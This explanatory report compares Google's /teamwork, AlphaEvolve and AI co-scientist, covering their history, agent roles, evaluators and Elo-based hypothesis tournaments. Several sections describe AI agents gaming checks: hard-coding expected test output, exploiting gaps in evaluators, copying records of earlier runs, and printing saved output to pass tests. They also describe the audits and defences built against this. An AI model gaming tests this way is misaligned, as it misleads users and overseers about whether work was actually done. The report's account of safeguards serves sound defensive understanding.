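# Google's /teamwork compared with AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist

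## The three systems and when each appeared

/teamwork is a command in Antigravity, Google's application for writing software and doing research with AI agents. A user types the command and describes a hard problem, and a team of agents works on it for hours or days. Google launched the command on 13 November 2026 in the Google Research post *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*. Vahab Mirrokni, the Google vice president who wrote the post, reported results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering, and noted that human experts had collaborated on all of them.

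Before /teamwork, Google had two well-known systems for research. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs against a numerical score, and AI co-scientist proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses. /teamwork overlaps with both, so a research group that wants to use one of Google's systems now has to work out which of the three fits its problem. The published successes are hard to compare, because a faster program, a proved theorem and a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish are checked in quite different ways.

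### Basic concepts

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, code or proofs on request. All three systems run on Gemini, Google's family of language models. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and Google charges developers by the token. In May 2026 Google had a team of agents write a small operating system from one prompt. The agents took in over 339 million tokens of input, and Google (2026) counted over 2.6 billion tokens in total, including the output, the model's intermediate reasoning and text reread from a cache. At Google's list prices the job would have cost about $917.

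An agent is a language model that works in steps. It runs a program or a web search, reads the result and picks the next step. A single agent does poorly on a long job, partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so engineers divide the job among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. In /teamwork, the orchestrator writes no code itself. The corresponding agent in AI co-scientist is called the Supervisor.

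A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a result, such as a test, a simulator, a reviewing agent or a person. Checkers matter because language models make plausible-sounding mistakes, and an agent given too hard a task may write the expected test output directly into the program, a problem Google's engineers described in May. For /teamwork, Google uses the word "falsifier" for a checker that tries to show that a candidate answer fails. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), a German trade article that covers the November post in detail, gives as examples a test suite, a simulator, hardware counters that measure speed, and Lean.

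Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A person or an agent writes the definitions, the claim and the argument in Lean, and the computer rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) suggests that such tools are attractive for teamwork of any kind because several workers can each take a fragment of a problem and later join the fragments without having to trust one another. People must still make sure that the claim in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

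### What goes in and what comes out

A logistics researcher with a program that plans routes for forty delivery vans could use AlphaEvolve to improve it. The researcher would supply the program and an evaluator, a second program that runs the planner on last month's orders and returns one number, such as the kilometres driven. AlphaEvolve would then return a rewritten planner with a better score. A researcher who cannot express the goal as a number cannot use the system. Kohli and Matias report in *Gemini for Science*, Google's May 2026 announcement of a set of tools for scientists, that the chemicals company BASF uses AlphaEvolve on its supply chains.

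AI co-scientist needs much less to start from. A plant biologist could type one sentence asking why one variety of wheat survives a drought that kills its close relatives. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes a system that responds to such a goal with new hypotheses, a research overview and experimental protocols. The biologist can add ideas along the way or comment on the output in plain language. The system returns only text, so the biologist would still need to test its hypotheses in a greenhouse.

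A physics group whose nightly simulation has become too slow could use /teamwork to speed it up. The group would open the code folder in Antigravity, type the command and ask for the same results in half the time. In the preview version, an agent first turns the request into a fuller brief, and the orchestrator takes over only after the user approves it (Matias, 2026, *A New Era of Discovery*). *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), adds that the brief sets the goal, scope, deliverables and acceptance conditions. The physicists would get back working code that had passed the agreed tests, while a mathematician using /teamwork might get back a proof.

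The physicists could also have used AlphaEvolve if they had first written an evaluator to time the simulation and compare its output with the old one's. /teamwork and AlphaEvolve compete directly for this kind of task. The wheat question suits /teamwork less well because no test suite or simulator can determine why a plant survives.

### From February 2025 to November 2026

AI co-scientist came first. Gottweis and Natarajan introduced it on 19 February 2025 and invited research organisations to apply for access as trusted testers. It ran on Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The public could not subscribe to either system.

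Antigravity, a tool for programmers, appeared in November 2025 alongside the model Gemini 3 Pro. AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity* summarises a launch-week talk by Kevin Hou, Antigravity's product engineering lead. He presented it as a single application with a code editor, a browser and an "Agent Manager", so that a developer could direct and inspect longer pieces of agent work.

Google made announcements about all three systems in May 2026, around its annual I/O conference. On 19 May the Antigravity team announced /teamwork-preview, a command that gave subscribers to the top plan the same arrangement of agents that had built the operating system. The team called it a research preview and warned that one or two tasks could use up a subscriber's weekly quota. Google also included the two older systems in Gemini for Science, its new collection of tools for scientists. Hypothesis Generation uses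 AI co-scientist. Computational Discovery combines AlphaEvolve with Empirical Research Assistance, a Google system that searches through thousands of variants of a scientific program for the one with the best score. The research paper on AI co-scientist came out in *Nature* the same week, fifteen months after the system's launch.

The preview expanded under the same name, and Varun Mohan later announced for the Antigravity team that subscribers on every paid plan could use it. On 31 August, Google (2026) published a summary of what Teamwork, the software framework behind the command, had done with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list included seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, a processor simulator, and speed improvements accepted into two open-source libraries. Much of the evidence for /teamwork therefore predates the November launch.

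Google then announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September. It opened the model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro* that the rollout that day included Antigravity. The command was still called "Teamwork Preview" two days later, when Fraga (2026) introduced it to Brazilian readers in *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes*.

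On 10 November Google made Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable model than Argon, generally available. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) mentioned that Antigravity was previewing a feature in which a team of agents divides up a project and checks its own work. This was almost certainly /swarm, a separate command that Google previewed in Antigravity together with Carbon, though the description could be mistaken for early news of /teamwork. Google's documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate through a shared message board, with a verifier to check the work.

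The launch on 13 November expanded a feature that had been in preview for six months and renamed it /teamwork. /boost, a lighter command that solves and checks everyday programming tasks in a loop, also seems to predate the launch, although KIberblick introduced both commands as new. The menu on Google's documentation page *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* lists /boost next to /teamwork, which appears there under its old preview name. The launch added support for Gemini 4 models, a scheme under which 10,000 academic researchers can apply for six months of free access, and the promise of further "patterns", which are ready-made ways of organising a team for a certain type of job.

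Some of those patterns were not yet available that day. The post's largest software results came from Rewrite, a pattern that translates a large body of code from one programming language to another. Google described Rewrite as "soon to be available", so outside users could not yet use it in November to attempt the same thing.

The May demonstration ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the August results on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the November software conversions on Gemini 4 Argon. Google was also revising the framework during those months. When a later team succeeds at something harder, the reason may be a better model, better organisation of the team, or both, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

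### How Google relates the three

In his May review of Google Research's work, Matias put AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve under scientific discovery. He put /teamwork-preview much further down, under developer productivity, and praised it for collapsing "multi-day engineering efforts into hours". His announcement of Gemini for Science, written with Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud, does not mention the command. But it does mention Antigravity, because Google had released Science Skills, a bundle that connects agents there to more than 30 life-science databases and tools.

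By November, Google was presenting /teamwork, originally a feature for programmers, as a tool for scientific research too, like AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist. The title of Mirrokni's post refers to advances in both science and engineering, and his list of fields begins with mathematics and chemistry. Neither his opening summary nor KIberblick's account of the post mentions AlphaEvolve or AI co-scientist.

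Google Research helped develop both AI co-scientist and /teamwork, and in both a supervising agent assigns tasks to specialist agents, some of which criticise the others' work. Kohli and Matias wrote in May that a new era of discovery would come from general agents rather than narrow, specialised models. That description fits /teamwork rather well, though they were introducing other tools at the time. None of this means Google has called /teamwork a successor to either system, and the older two remain in use inside Gemini for Science, so this report compares the three by function.

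The main points of comparison are access, range and verification. Access means who can use a system and on what terms. At first, AI co-scientist was open to trusted testers and /teamwork to paying subscribers. Range means the problems a system can take on. AlphaEvolve needs a goal that a program can score, while AI co-scientist can work from a sentence of English. Verification is the hardest to judge from announcements, because it depends on how a system's output was checked before Google called it a result. For AlphaEvolve, the first check is the evaluator that the user wrote.

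## How AlphaEvolve improves programs against a score

To solve a research problem, AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a program, scores each one with an evaluator, and builds new versions from those that scored well. This is an evolutionary algorithm, a type of search that imitates natural selection. Programmers have evolved code this way for decades, but they had to write the rules for altering it by hand. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes using language models instead, which can alter a program sensibly because they have learned from a great deal of code.

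FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already used a language model in this way. It could evolve only a single function of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of outputs from the model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file and usually needs only thousands of outputs.

### The loop

The user starts with a program that runs, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The user puts comment lines around the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and the rest is supposed to stay fixed. The user also describes the problem in words and writes the evaluator. A higher score always counts as better, so the evaluator for the van planner would return minus the number of kilometres driven.

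AlphaEvolve keeps the programs it has tried, along with their scores, in a database. At each step it picks one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the user's description and any background material, such as equations or research papers. The model replies with edits, each giving an exact passage of the parent program and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a new program, the evaluator scores it, and the result goes into the database. Many of these steps run at the same time, so one slow test does not hold up the others.

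AlphaEvolve can evolve programs that search for an answer, as well as programs that are themselves the answer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 67 mathematical problems, which usually used this search method when the goal was a good construction. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but a single call that yields a good search program can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The winning programs tend to make large changes early in a run and fine adjustments later.

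### A worked example with five circles

Google Cloud teaches new AlphaEvolve users with the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With five circles, the arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand.

Suppose the starting program puts one circle in the middle and one in each corner, all with a radius of one sixth. The score is 5 × 1/6, or 0.833. The model then proposes three edits to this program.

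| Program | What it does | Sum of radii | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Five circles of radius 0.1667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Big circles | Sets every radius to 0.25 and moves the corner circles to fit | 1.250 | minus infinity |
| Corner fit | Gives the corner circles a radius of 0.25 and the middle one 0.1036 | 1.104 | 1.104 |
| Growth loop | Enlarges all five circles together until they touch, at radius 0.2071 | 1.036 | 1.036 |

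"Big circles" has the largest sum, but its layout is invalid because the middle circle overlaps the corner circles. Their centres are only 0.354 from its centre, and the centres of two circles of radius 0.25 must be at least 0.5 apart. The evaluator in Google's exercise gives any overlapping layout a score of minus infinity and returns a note on what went wrong, which the model sees in later prompts.

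"Corner fit" now has the highest score. A search that kept only the top-scoring program would discard "Growth loop", although it may have more potential. The fixed numbers in "Corner fit" work only for five circles, while the loop could handle six or sixty. A later edit might let each circle in the loop grow at its own rate, which could raise its score to match or beat that of "Corner fit".

To avoid discarding such programs, AlphaEvolve uses a database inspired by two older techniques. One of them, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by features other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as typical features. If the cells are based on length, "Corner fit" replaces the starting program as the best short program, and "Growth loop" stays in the database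 as the best of the longer ones.

The other technique divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Novikov and colleagues give no sizes for either technique, but *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a search of the same type for programs that shorten text. It uses six islands of 48 cells each, and at fixed intervals each island sends copies of its best programs to its two neighbours. This lets a good idea spread without taking over the whole population at once.

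### Cheap tests, multiple scores and a mix of models

Checking five circles takes almost no time, but Novikov and colleagues allow for evaluations that use about 100 hours of computing per program. To avoid running such long tests on weak candidates, a user can arrange the tests in a cascade, where every program takes a quick test first and only those that do well go on to the longer ones. A van planner, for example, might have to handle one day's orders before it gets a whole month's. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search with OpenEvolve, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaEvolve, in which a cascade cut the computing to about an eighth of what full tests for every candidate would have needed. However, a cascade will also drop a program that does badly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

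An evaluator can return several scores. The van planner's evaluator might report both the distance driven and the planning time. If one planner found 900 kilometres of routes in ten minutes and another found 920 kilometres in five seconds, AlphaEvolve would keep both, because neither is better on both scores. Programs that no other program beats on every score form the Pareto frontier. A planner that took twelve minutes to find 930 kilometres would not be on it. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends no more than five scores, because with too many, nearly every program is best at something and the search has little basis for choosing between them.

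Novikov and colleagues often got better results on their main score when they also optimised others, so extra scores can help even a user who cares about only one. They suggest that programs which do well on different measures tend to be built differently, so the prompts give the model a wider range of ideas.

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. Google Cloud's packing exercise sends about 70% of calls to a newer Flash model and the rest to a newer Pro model. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheap one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but could beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate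 constructions. Runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model added variety.

### What the evaluator requirement rules out

AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each candidate or carry out experiments by hand. Novikov and colleagues put such experiments outside the system's scope. This requirement rules out the wheat question unless the biologist has a good simulation of the plant to use as the evaluator, and the winning program would then be only as reliable as the simulation.

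Google Cloud suggests turning judgement into a score by showing an expert pairs of results, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a scoring formula to those choices. Novikov and colleagues also built in an option for a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as how simple a program is. However, Google Cloud advises against using a model's raw grades as the main score, because they are slow and inconsistent and the search soon produces programs that exploit them.

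General statements are harder to prove this way. Anyone can check the layout found by "Corner fit", so it proves that five circles can reach a total of about 1.104, but it does not prove that no other layout does better. An evaluator also cannot test a claim about every possible number of circles, because it can run only finitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes asked for a program that would work for any problem size and scored it on a range of sizes. A high score suggested a general pattern, which then had to be proved separately. In one case, Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, proved the pattern, and AlphaProof, another Google system, formalized the proof in Lean.

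A user could in principle make Lean the evaluator and have AlphaEvolve search for the proof itself. But Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* warns that yes-or-no scores give the search too little guidance. The user would have to invent a partial score, such as the number of intermediate claims that Lean accepts, and a proof attempt can score well on that measure without getting any closer to its goal.

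Even a problem with a good scoring method may suit another tool better. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out linear programming, in which the objective and constraints are all linear, because existing methods already find exact answers. It also rules out writing working code from a description alone, which /teamwork accepts.

### What a score can and cannot catch

AlphaEvolve scores a program by running it, regardless of the model's description of it. The evaluator would reject "Big circles" even if the model described it as a breakthrough. The search can therefore continue for thousands of steps without building on the model's mistakes, provided the evaluator tests for them.

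If the evaluator checked that each circle lay inside the square but not whether the circles overlapped, five circles of radius 0.5 centred on the same point would score 2.5. Further search would only produce more programs that exploit the missing check. InfoQ's coverage of AlphaEvolve (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a program is fast but wrong in ways the tests do not cover.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists several ways this can happen. The search may raise one easy part of a combined score and neglect the rest, or break a rule because the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It may also exploit rounding errors or test data that has leaked into the program. The suggested defences include running each program twice to see whether the output changes, and assuming that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. Google Cloud also recommends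 testing the winning programs on data the search never used, which can expose a program that learned the test cases.

The marks around the editable code are another defence, but they may not be enough on their own. According to Google Cloud's packing exercise for new users, the model cannot change how its candidates are scored because the evaluator lies outside the marks. But the advice on reward hacking includes checking that the code outside the marks has not changed. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* documents that in OpenEvolve, the program that applied the edits did not enforce the marks at all.

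Google's advice on scoring faulty programs is inconsistent. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a failure score for any incorrect program, however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8. Partial credit helps the search by showing which programs are close to correct, but it could also rank a fast program with one serious bug above a slower correct one. A user can avoid this by scoring every faulty program below every correct one.

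### What Google added in 2026

AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. In the cloud version, Google runs the models, the database and the part that assembles prompts. The user runs the evaluator on any machine, from a laptop to a supercomputer, and sends back the scores (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). A run can cover up to 100,000 programs, but Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests starting with about 100. It recommends stopping and reworking the problem if the scores show no clear trend after roughly 1,550 programs.

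The models have changed too. Experiments created before 30 June used Gemini 2.5 Flash unless the user chose another model, and those created since 26 October use Gemini 4 Argon. Two AlphaEvolve results from the same year may therefore differ because they used different models, as with /teamwork.

Other additions help users set up the problem. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to prepare a mathematical problem for the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that experts spent many months finding the goals and constraints that led to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because a first evaluator may take only an afternoon to write and still reward the wrong thing. The team behind the study then built an interactive interface for creating and monitoring experiments.

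Google has also released AlphaEvolve Skills, sets of instructions that let a coding assistant set up an experiment, run the evaluation loop and put the best program back into the user's code. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, one Skill can advise on whether a problem suits AlphaEvolve and how to write its evaluator. The Skills work in Antigravity, so a user can now run AlphaEvolve from the same application as /teamwork.

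## How AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

AI co-scientist works on questions for which nobody can write an evaluator, such as why one variety of wheat survives a drought. It generates many hypotheses, uses a language model to compare them in pairs, and ranks them by their wins and losses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design, and the version published in *Nature* in May 2026 keeps most of it.

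Their running example is a research goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. The goal is to propose a new hypothesis about how a chemical change to a nuclear pore protein could cause ALS, along with a feasible experiment to test it. Nuclear pores are the channels through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the example is only an illustration and may contain errors.

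### From a research goal to a hypothesis

The system first turns the goal into a plan that lists what the scientist wants and how to judge the results. The criteria in the ALS plan include novelty, feasibility, and that the hypothesis "should be correct". A safety check rejects dangerous goals at this stage, and a later one keeps dangerous hypotheses out of the tournament.

The Supervisor then puts tasks in a queue and assigns agents to them. All the agents use the same Gemini 2.0 model, each with its own instructions. The Supervisor regularly counts the hypotheses that still need a review, tracks the tournament's progress, and compares how well new ideas do against improved versions of old ones. It uses these figures to decide which agents should do more work and when to stop the run.

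The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It can search the web for papers and build on them, or simulate a discussion among experts who criticise one another's ideas until they settle on one. For the ALS goal, it proposed that cell stress alters two pore proteins, Nup98 and Nup62, which then trap a third protein, TDP-43, at the pore and disrupt traffic into and out of the nucleus. Researchers already knew that TDP-43 forms clumps outside the nucleus in most ALS cases. The agent also outlined an experiment to stress motor neurons from patients and healthy people and look for changes to the two pore proteins.

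### Reviews

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews each hypothesis without outside sources and quickly discards those that are flawed or already known. It gives the rest a full review with a literature search. In the ALS case, the agent found that earlier papers had covered the TDP-43 clumps and the faulty transport, but not the idea that stress starts the process by altering those two pore proteins. It also criticised the hypothesis for not explaining why motor neurons would suffer more than other cells.

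In another review, deep verification, the agent breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and judges each one separately, which can expose a weak step in a persuasive hypothesis. One of the ALS assumptions was that stress causes chemical changes to proteins, and the agent found strong evidence for it. When an assumption is wrong, the agent considers whether the whole hypothesis depends on it, because a later revision can fix a minor error.

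The agent can also go through a proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to look for where it might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this review depends on the assumption that language models can predict how such processes unfold.

### The tournament

The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. For top-ranked hypotheses, the model first writes a debate among imaginary experts, usually three to five turns long. Lower-ranked ones get a single comparison that takes less compute. The model's instructions for the debate are to consider how likely each hypothesis is to be correct, and how novel, detailed and practically useful it is.

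In the published ALS match, the nuclear-pore hypothesis beat one in which one of the cell's general stress responses triggers the disease. The imaginary experts wanted more evidence that this response could be a cause of the damage and not just a reaction to it. One of them preferred the nuclear-pore hypothesis because it was more focused, its experiments were standard, and many of the antibodies needed to start testing it were already on sale.

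Each result changes the two hypotheses' Elo ratings, a scoring system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. If a hypothesis has rating A and its opponent has rating B, its expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

An expected score of 0.5 means an even match. After the match, the hypothesis gets a new rating:

new A = A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K limits how far one match can move a rating. K is often 32 in chess.

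Suppose the nuclear-pore hypothesis has just entered at 1200 and beats a rival rated 1400. The 200-point difference divided by 400 is 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. With K at 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. It rises to 1224 and the rival falls to 1376. If the rival had won, it would have taken only about 8 points from the newcomer. The newcomer would need five straight wins over this rival to overtake it, so one odd verdict has little effect on the ratings.

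Comparing every pair of 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 debates. To save computing, the Ranking agent gives priority to new and high-ranked hypotheses. It also tends to match similar ones, using a similarity map from the Proximity agent. As a result, very different hypotheses may rarely meet or share opponents, which would make the gap between their ratings less meaningful. The map also helps the system remove duplicates and show the scientist a range of ideas.

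### How the hypotheses improve

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones. It may combine two of them, simplify one to make it easier to test, or look for papers that fill a gap in the reasoning. It can also move away from the existing ideas. The original always stays in the tournament and the new version gets its own rating, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.

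The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates. For ALS, a very common criticism was that a proposed mechanism might be a result of the disease and not its cause. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, so their work can improve without retraining the model. The Meta-review agent also writes the final research overview, which proposes experiments and can suggest specialists for the scientist to contact.

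Scientists can step in throughout the run by changing the goal, pointing the system to particular papers or reviewing hypotheses by hand. They can also enter their own ideas in the tournament, where the Evolution agent may combine them with others. Gottweis and colleagues tried this with experts' best guesses on 15 research goals. The system developed new versions of these guesses, and their ratings at first rose in step with those of the system's own hypotheses, then overtook them. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

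### What more computing time buys

With more computing time, the system can repeat this cycle more often. It produces more hypotheses and runs more matches, and later hypotheses benefit from more rounds of criticism. The extra matches also make each rating a steadier measure of the model's preferences.

Gottweis and colleagues measured how hypothesis ratings changed during runs on 203 research goals, most of them biomedical. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten equal groups in the order the system produced them. On average, both the best rating and the average of the ten best were higher in the later groups. On the 15 goals from experts, the ratings showed no sign of levelling off.

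But the system produces these ratings itself. The judges' criticisms go into the next round's instructions, so later hypotheses may rate higher because they are better science or only because they suit the judges better. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating may favour features that have little to do with accuracy or with what scientists want. They did find that higher-rated answers to multiple-choice science questions were more often correct, but open research questions have no known answers to check the ratings against.

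### The 2026 version

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, describes the same six specialist agents and the same kind of tournament as the 2025 version. The Supervisor now works more like a planner that breaks the goal into steps, whereas in 2025 it mainly set how often each agent should run.

Google DeepMind reports that the system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against scientific literature and data. The system can consult ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and UniProt, a database of proteins. In 2025, Gottweis and colleagues listed using major public databases as future work. Google DeepMind is also testing the system with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in some research collaborations. It added safety filters after evaluations of whether people could misuse the system to cause chemical,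 biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

Outside researchers cannot examine all of this for themselves, because, as Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* notes, the full source code is not public.

### What a model's judgement can verify

AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament, where a model reads two written arguments and picks one without any new observation of a cell or a plant. AlphaEvolve instead runs each program and scores the result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that this kind of check requires almost no resources.

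The Elo rating measures how often a model prefers a hypothesis to others in the same tournament. Gottweis and Natarajan state that it is "not based on an independent ground truth". In the standard formula, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200. Even if every hypothesis in a tournament were false, some would still finish well above 1200. A rating of 1500 for an ALS hypothesis also can't be compared with a rating of 1500 for a wheat hypothesis, because the two competed against different hypotheses.

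The nuclear-pore hypothesis won its match partly because it would be easy to test, which is a sensible reason to test it first but not evidence that ALS starts at the nuclear pores.

Without running an experiment, a model can usefully check whether published findings contradict a hypothesis, whether someone has already proposed it, whether its reasoning is coherent, and whether the proposed experiment is practical. Gottweis and colleagues note that AI co-scientist may miss earlier work because it relies on open-access papers. It also has little access to failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish but experienced researchers in a field often know about. Because the same model writes, reviews and judges the hypotheses, a mistaken assumption could pass all three stages unless a source contradicts it.

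Debate cannot establish that a proposed mechanism operates in a living cell. The hypothesis in the ALS example depends on altered pore proteins trapping TDP-43. The Reflection agent found no direct evidence that they would, and concluded that this needed an experiment.

### A shortlist for experiments

Google says AI co-scientist provides a shortlist of hypotheses for scientists to test, with citations for its claims. Google DeepMind describes it as a research partner that does not replace scientific expertise, and holds users responsible for what they do with the output. Nature Asia reports that the research team wants a scientist to always be involved. In one of the laboratory tests, oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five to try on cancer cells. The ranking can be useful even if many of the top hypotheses are wrong, as long as they include more good ideas than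 the scientists would otherwise have picked.

Citations make the claims easier to check, but the scientist still has to judge how well each source supports them. One paper cited in the review of the ALS hypothesis was about nuclear pores in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease. The Reflection agent noted the difference and used the paper only as general support for the idea that these pores can fail in brain diseases.

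*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a Google and MIT FutureTech survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, in which nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. More hypotheses will not help these researchers much unless the ranking is good enough to show which ones they can safely leave untested.

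## How /teamwork divides a problem and tests the answers

/teamwork splits a problem into parts, assigns them to different agents, and has other agents or ordinary programs look for flaws in the results. AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist do not split problems this way. Every candidate in AlphaEvolve is a whole program, and every entry in AI co-scientist's tournament is a whole hypothesis.

Google described the first version of the design in May 2026, in its account of the operating system that a team of agents had built. The agents' instructions were many thousands of lines long, but the engineers otherwise used existing Antigravity features, such as parallel agents and scheduled tasks.

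### The seven roles

Suppose the physics group asks for its nightly simulation to run in half the time. The Sentinel, which Google compares to a front-desk manager, writes a brief for the group to approve. It then starts the Orchestrator and monitors the project, but doesn't write code or make technical decisions. The Orchestrator breaks the job into milestones and assigns them to other agents. The milestones might include finding the slow part, replacing it and testing the new version.

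An Explorer reads the requirements and the logs of earlier attempts, then writes a strategy but no code. A Worker follows the strategy, builds the program and runs the tests. A Reviewer then checks the Worker's design, how it handles unusual cases, and whether the new part fits the others. The Critic tries to make the program fail, perhaps by running it with no particles or with a very long time step. Finally, the Auditor looks for signs that the team has faked its result.

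The roles had changed somewhat by December. 雷峰网 describes a Critic that checks reasoning and code, a Challenger that looks for counterexamples, and a Success Auditor that tests the finished work from end to end. The new Critic sounds much like the old Reviewer, and the Challenger sounds much like the old Critic, so the same name may refer to different jobs in different accounts.

### Keeping a long run going

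The operating-system build used 93 agents, and no model could fit all their reports in its context at once. So when the number of agents the Orchestrator has started reaches a limit, it writes its full state into handover files, stops its background tasks and starts a successor with the same goals and permissions. The successor continues the work from those files, and the old Orchestrator shuts down.

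A successor has only the files to work from. If its predecessor didn't record why an approach was hopeless, the successor may try it again.

雷峰网 explains that agents pass on the project's goals, plan, progress, dependencies and test records instead of a whole conversation. Each agent gets only the files and tools it needs for its task. KIberblick describes this as a way to stop agents from losing track of their work over several days.

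In the developer forum thread *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, one user complained that the preview had dumped dozens of documents into the working folder and asked for a setting to send them elsewhere.

Agents also get stuck, for instance in an endless loop or a build that never finishes. A scheduled task checks the files where agents record their progress. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel restarts the stuck process. The check would not catch an agent that keeps updating its file without making progress.

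### The final audit

If the physicists' test compares the new simulation's output with a saved file, a Worker could pass by printing that file. The Auditor reads the code to look for tricks like this and for functions that look complete but do nothing. This audit is separate from the checks on whether the code is correct.

When the Orchestrator concludes that it has met every milestone, the framework requires a final audit before the Sentinel can tell the user the job is done. Google added such safeguards after agents in an early operating-system run copied from leftover records of previous runs. AlphaEvolve users must build most of their defences against cheating into the evaluator themselves.

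Copying code is acceptable for some tasks but not others. The physicists would be glad if a Worker used a fast, well-tested library, but an agent that copied a published operating system would not have shown that it could write one. 雷峰网 lists three verification modes with different rules on copying. Development allows ordinary reuse of code, Demo limits outside code in the core of the program, and Benchmark requires the team to write its own implementation and pass strict checks. The approved brief fixes the acceptance conditions, so a Worker should not be able to meet them later by editing the tests.

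### Patterns for programming

Google has since added patterns to the framework. A pattern sets out the roles, what each agent may do, what a stage must deliver before the next one can begin, and what happens if a stage fails. The framework picks a pattern to suit the task, and the Orchestrator runs it. 雷峰网 names Distributed Coding, for work spread over many files, and Iterative Coding, for code in which one change affects the next.

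Rewrite translates each module of a program only after the modules it depends on. For example, a music player might have one module that reads files, a second that uses the file reader to decode sound, and a third that uses both to play the sound. Agents translate the file reader first. They can start on the decoder only when the new file reader compiles, meaning that the computer can turn it into a runnable program without finding errors. They translate the playback module last. Without this rule, an agent could write the decoder to work with a made-up stand-in for the file reader, and nobody might notice the mismatch until the modules were combined.

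A module that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so Rewrite also runs the original program's tests, unaltered. These tests are a strong check because they were written before the agents started and cannot reflect the agents' misunderstandings of the code. But they may have gaps. KIberblick reports that the first translation of a Google video decoder ran four times slower than the original, although its output matched bit for bit. The translation became faster than the original only after the agents received a speed target and tools for finding slow code.

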